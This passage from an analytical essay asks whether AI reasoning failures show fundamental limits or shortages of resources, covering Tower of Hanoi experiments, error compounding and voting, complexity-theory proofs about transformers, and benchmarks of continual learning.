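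*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers gave the models 25 attempts at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their success rate fell sharply to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

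The team then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so a model only had to carry it out, but performance still collapsed at about the same problem size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This seems to be a strong case for a fundamental limit, since the models had more of the obvious resource available and did not use it.

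Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiments had partly measured how much a model would write. Lawsen had written the reply largely with Claude Opus and later called it a joke filled with errors, as The Decoder reported. Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of its arguments are right, however, so each is still worth checking.

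At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens a move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, and a list for 13 disks takes 81,910, which does not. A shortage of output tokens could therefore explain failures at 13 or more disks, but not failures at eight, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from a later version of their paper.

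In the corrected version of the reply, Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short by choice. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, so it doesn't explain the mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues found. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten.

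Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. In a few trials, the models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that they could have discovered it, since, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, such programs probably appear in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues compare the use of tools here to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. Forbidding tools is reasonable in a test of reasoning, but the test for AGI concerns practical tasks, and a chief executive is allowed to use a spreadsheet. A system that can write and run the program therefore has no fundamental limit at the Tower of Hanoi.

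Lawsen was clearly right about another of the four puzzles, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The Apple team included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored the models as failing them. They later dropped these cases and noted that most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

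*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model solved cases with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, cases which have few solutions. A score that stays at zero is worth interpreting only after someone has checked that the task is possible.

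### How small errors add up

A small, constant error rate can produce much the same sudden collapse in performance as a limit on ability. If a system makes a mistake on each move with probability e, it completes n moves without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. A first mistake at around move 100 suggests an error rate of about 1%. A system with that rate would solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and eight disks 8% of the time. It would almost never solve ten disks, even though its error rate per move stays the same.

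Compounding errors do not explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point whatever the size of the puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Compounding also does not explain why the amount of reasoning fell. Length probably accounts for only part of the collapse, and the success rates alone are not enough to determine how much.

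The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. A system with an error rate of 1% per move has an even chance of completing 69 moves without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single moves, this tenfold gain would appear as a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

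Even a system with a low error rate is unlikely to finish a long enough puzzle. With an error rate of 0.001 per move, the chance of solving a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi (1,023 moves) is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. With twenty disks (1,048,575 moves), the chance falls to about 10^−456. To have an even chance at twenty disks, a system would need to make fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves. Alternatively, it could catch its mistakes as they happen.

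### Splitting the task

If a system fails at a long task, the tester can split the task into pieces and give it those instead. If the system succeeds on every piece, this suggests that it had the abilities it needed but could not keep them working together for long enough. A piece that the system repeatedly fails shows the tester where to look for a limit.

The first attempts to do this with the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, but it still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without end.

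In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. These were single runs with two models, so the exact sizes mean little. Still, someone who stopped there would have had a reasonable case for a fundamental limit, because more tokens, a different harness and smaller steps had all failed to prevent the collapse.

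In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues split the task differently and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning as reasoning models do. Each call to the model handled one move, and the prompt contained only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

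Several things had changed at once, so it is hard to say which mattered. Su and colleagues had shown the model its full history of moves, and Meyerson and colleagues left it out. Leaving it out may have helped, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context includes their earlier mistakes, and that this also happens in larger models. The strategy in the prompt also differed. Apple had supplied a recursive program, which requires a model to keep track of many unfinished sub-problems. The later prompt had a rule that does not require this: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that does not involve it.

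The effect of voting can be roughly separated from that of the short prompts and the simple rule. Meyerson and colleagues put the model's error rate on a single move at around one in a thousand for answers of normal length. Without voting, that implies a success rate of about 36% on ten disks, a size at which the earlier attempts had failed almost completely. The short prompts and the simple rule therefore improved performance considerably even without voting.

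Whether this overturns Apple's conclusion depends on which system is being judged. If it is a model alone, which must write out its whole answer, Apple's finding of a collapse still holds. If a harness and repeated calls count as resources, the failure was a shortage of resources, because with them a small model of the same period completed a task more than 4,000 times as long as the one at which reasoning models had been failing.

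The harness objection has force here, though, because people chose the strategy, decided what counted as a step and wrote both into the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not insight. They note that models often propose the same strategy unprompted. In a small follow-up, they had the model split multiplication problems itself, and it solved all the five-digit cases and about 95% of the six-digit ones. For a task with no known strategy, a tester who wrote the plan would have solved much of the problem. They also leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or can be split only with an impractical amount of computation.

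### Whether errors repeat

Voting can keep errors from ruining a long task only if the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong vote on a move does not make another wrong vote on that move more likely. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability e = 0.001 and, to be pessimistic, that wrong votes always agree. A majority of three is wrong when at least two votes are wrong, which has probability 3e² − 2e³, or about three in a million. A majority of five is wrong when at least three votes are wrong, which has probability of about 10e³, or one in a hundred million.

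| Votes on each move | Chance of a wrong move | Success on 10 disks | Success on 20 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 36% | practically nil |
| Majority of three | 3 in a million | 99.7% | 4% |
| Majority of five | 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% | 99% |
| First to lead by three | 1 in a billion | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The last row shows the rule that Meyerson and colleagues used. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins by a lead of k with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Most moves need only three votes, and the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of success at this error rate, a million moves need a lead of three, and a billion moves need a lead of four.

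None of this works if errors repeat. Suppose the system makes the same number of mistakes overall, but always on the same one move in a thousand, and always in the same way. A twenty-disk puzzle would then contain about 1,049 such moves, any one of which would ruin the solution, and voting would confirm the wrong answer on each. Voting can even make errors more frequent. If the system gets a move wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of five samples is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

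To tell a fundamental limit from a shortage of resources, a tester can run the system twice on the same steps and count the steps that fail both times. With 10,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, each run should contain about ten mistakes. If the mistakes in the two runs are independent, the chance that any step fails both times is about 1%. If they repeat perfectly, every step that fails in the first run will fail in the second. Meyerson and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4.1 mini and found no steps that failed both times.

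That result rules out widespread repetition but can easily miss rare trouble spots. Finding none in 10,000 steps is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, which would mean more than 300 bad steps in the full puzzle. The full puzzle did have a few, including step 10,241, where the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its stack, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. It took 18 answers for the correct move to lead the vote by three.

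The system made such runs of similar mistakes rarer by discarding suspicious answers before counting votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers also tended to come from confused reasoning. Discarding both kinds reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were wrong. This is also a change to the harness, and it includes no information about where the disks should go.

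Repetition seems to partly explain the earlier failures. When models in Su and colleagues' simulator returned to a position in the eight-disk puzzle, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time, even though they had information showing that it led back to the same position. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks without randomness in its answers but solved 18.2% of cases with it. Without randomness, a model gives the same answer every time, so using more compute to ask it again doesn't help.

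Having agents check each other is a more ambitious version of voting, with the same weakness. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of when such checks work, finds that the million-step result has the structure its theory recommends. But the theory assumes the checks are sound, and it does not cover open debate, where agents' messages may be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong".

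A tester who finds a repeated error should try to break the repetition before calling it a limit. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or adding some noise to it, so that the model doesn't start from the same place each time. They also suggest using several different models, but this changes the system being tested, and a success would show only what the group can do. If the same mistake persists after rewording, a different harness and as much compute as the ceiling allows, the tester has about as good a case for a fundamental limit as experiments can provide. The tester should list the remedies tried alongside the verdict, so that anyone who thinks of another can test it.

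## What mathematical proofs say about the limits of AI models

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical proof can rule out every remedy, but only for a precisely defined system, and often only under an unproven assumption. Before using a proof to establish a fundamental limit, testers should check that the theorem describes the system they are testing and that nobody has disproved its assumptions. In October 2026, an assumption that researchers had used since 1999 turned out to be false.

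### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The classic example concerns the perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that such machines cannot compute some simple functions, such as exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

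Call the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. When only the first input is 1, the total is w1 and the output must be 1, so w1 > t. For the same reason, w2 > t. Adding these gives w1 + w2 > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so w1 + w2 cannot be above t. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so no amount of data or training can produce one.

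Adding one hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output removes the limit. For example, one hidden unit can output 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and another can output 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. If only one input is 1, only the first hidden unit outputs 1, so the answer is 1. If both inputs are 1, both hidden units output 1, so the difference is 0 and the answer is 0.

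The limit is therefore fundamental for single-layer perceptrons. Whether it was ever fundamental for neural networks depends on whether adding a layer makes a new kind of system, and today most people would probably say it makes a larger system of the same kind. Still, knowing that suitable weights exist does not tell us how to find them, and backpropagation, the usual method for training hidden layers, became widely known only in 1986. What a network can represent is a separate question from what it can learn, and the proofs about modern models also fall into these two groups.

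### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once and combines information from different positions. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of this work before it produces a token, whether the input has ten words or a hundred thousand. It can do an enormous amount of calculation in each round, but a long calculation in which each step depends on the last may need more rounds than the model has.

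Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this intuition into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a set value. The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, so that doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of digits to each. A small block of gates can then do each part of a layer's arithmetic, including averages over the whole input. Since the number of layers is fixed, stacking these blocks gives a circuit of fixed depth. The number of gates grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The set of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC0.

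Some ordinary problems probably lie outside TC0. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model must read a list of swaps and give the cups' final order. A transformer cannot do this in one pass for lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that theorists generally believe is larger. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a transformer also cannot solve every system of linear equations in one pass.

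The theorem implies much less about any particular task. It applies only to large enough inputs, so it does not rule out a model that handles 50 swaps, or 5,000. Real models also have a maximum input size. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a context window of 256,000 tokens. The theorem is also about solving a problem perfectly, while the test for AGI requires a stated success rate on tasks of a stated size. A model that must fail on some very long lists could still pass.

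Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated more broadly that any design as parallel as the transformer will probably have similar limits. Parallelism lets developers train transformers at a massive scale. If the speculation is correct, it also restricts what larger models can do in one pass, and adding compute of the same kind would not remove the restriction.

### Writing out intermediate steps

Language models can use more than one pass to answer. They write a token, add it to the input and run again, so each pass can continue from what earlier passes wrote. In the cup problem, a model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass has to handle at most one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem explicitly excludes models that read their own output.

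*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much chain of thought adds to a transformer's computational power depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
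| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as tracking the cups; at most, problems solvable in roughly n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A few extra tokens help little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list a result showing that models with that many steps stay within TC0.

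For longer outputs, the proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, so a calculation of t steps takes t tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine would read next. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol the machine wrote then.

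This construction uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, and a slightly unusual way of normalising the numbers. The idealisation seems to matter less than it did in 2023, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report a more recent proof that transformers with the standard form of attention can simulate any Turing machine if they can write for as long as they need. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a trained model will avoid the small errors that spoiled long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi.

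Under this test, a proved limit on what a model can compute in one pass can count as a lack of resources once the system includes the model's own notes. The weights and design stay the same, and only the compute used to run the model increases. The one-pass theorem therefore describes a different system from a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, and critics who cite it against such a model are misapplying it. The theorem is more relevant when a model has very little time, as might be the case if it has to steer a machine and cannot stop to write anything.

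A transformer cannot solve problems outside P, even with a polynomial number of steps. These may include the general form of many scheduling and planning problems. No ordinary computer program could solve them efficiently either, and there is no sign that people can, so this limit is no reason to rank AI below human managers or chemists.

### Whether a system can learn human-like intelligence from data

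A network might be able to represent human-like intelligence even if no practical method could find the right weights. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to prove that no such method exists. They call creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the resources required grow faster than any polynomial. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

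In the argument, an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can freely draw examples of situations paired with what people did in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses an appropriate behaviour more often than guessing would. If a quarter of the possible behaviours are appropriate, the program only has to be right slightly more than 25% of the time. The margin over guessing may shrink as the situations become more complex, provided that it shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial.

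The proof is meant to show that any method for this task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, a computer receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues give the strings to Ingenia's learning method as if they were situations, with the labels as behaviours. If the method returns a program that beats chance, then a short program can predict the labels, and if it doesn't, no short program can.

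Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. An efficient learning method would therefore let us solve all of those problems efficiently, which most theorists believe is impossible.

The disagreement is about giving the labelled strings to a method designed for human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is the distribution of situations and human responses in the informal account, but any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in the proof. A method could learn from human data but fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not solve the hard problem.

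Human behaviour has a lot of structure that arbitrary strings lack. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules. Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines have already learned. Replacing human-like cognition with "image recognition" leaves the mathematics unchanged, but implies that no method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The argument would even make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than a medium grey.

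This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The remaining claim, that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce, was already well known, as Guerzhoy notes. Some patterns can't be learned efficiently, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling procedure designed to be practically impossible to reverse), but nobody has shown that human behaviour in general resembles them.

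A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns of every kind. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote, and if not, the problem may be hard only because this useful part was left out. The repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which van Rooij and colleagues do not provide.

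Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is learnable. But current language models add to the doubts about the proof, because they predict the next word people write far more accurately than chance, and writing is a large part of human behaviour. The test also doesn't require a system to imitate people. A model that learns by trial and error might run a company well while making decisions no human manager would.

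Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give a different reason for calling AGI mathematically impossible. They argue that people, and the processes that show intelligence, are complex systems, and that no model we can build will capture their behaviour. They apply this especially to open-ended, non-ergodic environments, where past averages are a poor guide to the future. Markets are arguably like this, so the argument matters for running a company. However, chief executives cannot model the market accurately either, and some still do well. To establish a limit, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that matching human performance requires a better model of the world than people have.

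### Unavoidable errors

Other proofs show that a language model must sometimes give false answers. One builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a model answers all such questions with yes or no. Somebody could write a program that contains a copy of the model, asks it whether this same program will stop, and then does the opposite of what the model predicts. The model would be wrong about that program, and a larger model would be wrong about a program built the same way around it.

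Much the same reasoning applies to people. A person who has to answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?" will be wrong either way. People can avoid this by declining to answer, but a model can do that too.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more practical result in 2023 about facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. Roughly speaking, if a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it will produce false statements at least as often as the share of these facts that appeared only once in training. A person who had heard each birthday once and always had to name a date would also make mistakes. The model and the person could both avoid many mistakes by saying "I don't know" or looking up the date.

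These proofs would rule out AGI only if AGI required a system never to be wrong, a standard no human expert could meet. If the standard sets a realistic success rate, whether a system qualifies depends on how often it makes errors and whether it can catch them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns learning in general. Suppose a problem assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible problems. A learner sees the correct answers for seven inputs and has to predict the eighth. Two of the 256 problems fit those seven answers, one with a 0 for the eighth input and one with a 1. If all 256 are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, however sophisticated its method.

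The theorem extends this to larger problems. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other on inputs it has not seen. No method can therefore outperform the others on every problem, so LeCun was right to reject that kind of generality in his exchange with Hassabis.

But the average gives equal weight to every problem, and almost all of them have no pattern. The problems that people care about usually have patterns. Similar molecules often have similar effects on the body, and last month's customers are more likely than strangers to buy this month. A learner with a built-in bias toward such patterns, called an inductive bias, will do better on these problems and worse on patternless ones that nobody needs to solve. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, a design that seems to learn easily from photographs because its inductive bias suits them.

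The theorem therefore does not rule out ability across the human range. It applies to brains too, and people still learn. Guerzhoy acknowledges that we may never find good inductive biases for AGI, but nobody has proved that finding them is impossible.

### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Unlike the results about exclusive-or, Turing's halting problem and no free lunch, the limits on transformers and the intractability claim depend on unproved assumptions about computational difficulty.

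The assumption disproved in 2026 concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Under a strong version, SETH, no method does substantially better than trying every setting when the conditions can involve more variables.

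OpenAI's model found an algorithm that refutes both. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like n × log log n / √(log n). For any positive constant c, this is smaller than cn once n is large enough.

Results that assumed ETH or SETH have lost that support, although Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. One of these results concerns transformers: in 2022, Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that if SETH holds, the time needed to compute attention grows roughly with the square of the input's length. With SETH refuted, this result no longer proves that long inputs must take this long to process, but the refutation does not itself provide a faster method.

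The algorithm makes no practical difference to solving 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Any formula that fits in a computer's memory is therefore as hard to solve as before. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method.

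The refutation does not change the status of the other results in this section. Merrill and Sabharwal's limits depend on TC0 being smaller than classes such as NC1 and P, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta described whether TC0 equals P as an open question. The intractability claim starts from an NP-hard problem, so it needs an assumption close to P ≠ NP but strong enough to cover randomized methods.

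P versus NP remains open. OpenAI's algorithm gives no new results for some well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, theorists had considered proving VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

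Most theorists still expect P and NP to differ. Fortnow's fellow blogger Bill Gasarch gives one reason in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, though he grants that this is "not mathematical evidence". By then, ETH had survived 27 years of such attempts. If P equaled NP, the intractability proof would fail even for arbitrary data, since a polynomial-time method could then learn any pattern that a short, fast program produces. The limits on a single pass might still hold, because TC0 could still be smaller than P.

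## Whether learning from experience is a fundamental gap

Critics most often call two gaps fundamental, though no one has proved that either is. The first is a lack of continual learning, meaning that models stop making lasting improvements from experience once their developers release them. The second is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need too many examples to learn something new. A chief executive with either gap would not keep the job for long, because the work requires remembering lessons from week to week and learning what to avoid from only a few failures.

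### How current models learn

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026), a benchmark paper from October, describes learning with a single formula. A system has weights θ and a stored state s, which is everything it keeps outside the weights. An experience e changes one or both through an update rule U:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

In most language models in use today, θ′ = θ because the developer fixes the weights before release. Anything the model learns during use must therefore be stored in s.

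For a short job, learning within the context window is enough. If a user shows a model three invoices filed in an unusual way, the model can often file the fourth correctly, because everything in the window influences its answer. This is fast and needs few examples, but the model loses what it learned when the text leaves the window. A model that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in 20 days.

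A harness can let the model save a lesson to a file and load it months later, but the model has to recognise that the lesson is worth saving, put it into words and find it again at the right moment. People keep notes too, but they also learn things that are hard to write down. Experienced negotiators, for example, have a feel for when the other side is bluffing, but few could explain it well enough for a beginner to use.

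Changing the weights might capture skills of this sort, but new training can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. For example, suppose a model outputs w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and both weights are 1. The model has learned task A, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. It then trains only on task B, which is to answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training moves w1 to 0 and leaves w2 at 1, because its input is 0. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 2 to 1.

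Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, and training on A and B together would have found them. So the forgetting comes from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity. Mixing old examples into new training is one of several remedies researchers developed in 2016 and 2017. Others restrict changes to important weights or add new parts to the network.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the weights fixed, because one set can then serve every customer. A model that learned from one firm's files might reveal them to another, so each firm would need its own copy.

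### Whether notes are enough

Brockman considers both the location of memory and the choice of architecture to be details. In the same Stratechery interview, he said that two years earlier OpenAI would have expected models to need very long contexts, but that a scratchpad with shorter contexts "just goes unreasonably far".

*Learning on the Job* (2026) provides experimental evidence that a system can learn from experience without changing its weights. Its agent had frozen weights and used an external memory to learn from being told whether it had succeeded and from later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed, but the other 62 remained unsolved.

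A strong model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from the earlier ones. To measure learning, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the improvement with experience divided by the largest improvement possible. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25%.

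The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, poker and maintaining software. Each task has a hidden pattern that a model could not know from its training, and domain experts checked that the task was realistic and that experience should help. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and it earns more by using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

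The best system had a gain of 25.4%. It simply kept its full history in the context window. For three models, Asawa and colleagues tested both this and a notepad that the model maintained for itself:

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% (± 3.6) | 18.2% (± 3.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% (± 9.1) | 7.8% (± 3.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% (± 3.8) | 9.4% (± 3.0) |

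Two of the three models learned less from their own notes than from the raw record. More elaborate memory software gave mixed results. With GPT-5.4, a system called Mem0 did as well as using the full history, while one called ACE gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. A larger memory would not fix that, because the feedback is already in memory.

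These results suggest that notes are not yet a full substitute for human learning, but they are weak evidence of a fundamental limit. The 25.4% is a share of the largest possible improvement, and people might also fall well short of that. Each series also had only tens of problems, which favours keeping the whole history. The history of running a company for several years would not fit in the context window, so the system would have to rely on notes or on changes to its weights.

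It is also unclear whether better models close the gap. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and more expensive model than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5% with its full history. But when Anthropic had models play the card game Slay the Spire, keeping notes in files helped the later Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Claude Opus 4.8. To find out whether scale helps, a tester should measure the gain for several models of increasing strength with the same harness.

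### Learning over a series of work assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on work that looks more like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. In one, an engineer's assistant has to compare two versions of a chip design, diagnose a bug, adapt a fix, check its security and write a notice for customers. The 17 combinations of model and harness had frozen weights but could keep notes from one task to the next.

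The best system was Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness. With one chance to revise each assignment after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks. Much of what looks like poor learning here comes from the scoring, because a system that fails an assignment can't attempt the rest of that task, and the remaining assignments count as failures. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks. When it reached the second, third, fourth and fifth assignments, it passed them 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the time. A system with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five in about 24% of tasks, close to Opus 5's 23%.

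Performance does not obviously collapse as the work goes on, although the comparison is rough because the hardest tasks drop out early. Assignments also have about 27 requirements on average, and the system has to meet all of them to pass. Even with an independent 99% chance of meeting each requirement, it would pass only about 76% of assignments.

The CLE Team acknowledges that its experiment does not isolate the benefit of remembered experience, which would take a second run in which the harness forgets everything between tasks. The results do show that performance depends heavily on the harness. Across the same six models, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2% of assignments and OpenClaw 16.8%. Inferring a fundamental limit from the OpenClaw results alone would therefore have been premature.

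*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) applies a similar idea to machine-learning research, where an agent proposes a model, runs experiments and submits its best attempt within a fixed budget. It separately measures how earlier projects affect where the agent starts, what it explores and how good its final result is. This helps because an agent that merely reuses its last solution may start well but then explore too little.

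### Changing the weights after release

None of these benchmarks tests the most direct remedy, a system that updates its weights as it works. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks such updating is necessary. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed believe the world is vastly more complex than any system in it, so any fixed set of weights is only an approximation that will go out of date, and the system has to keep revising it. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

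But even Sutton, one of the best-known critics of today's models, expects engineers to be able to fix catastrophic forgetting. He calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn this way, so they have an interest in both claims.

In September 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote under *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025) that the absence of continual learning made the models of the time "clearly non-AGI". But Nesov thought that some form of continued training after release would probably not need larger models, though nobody knew how hard it would be to work out.

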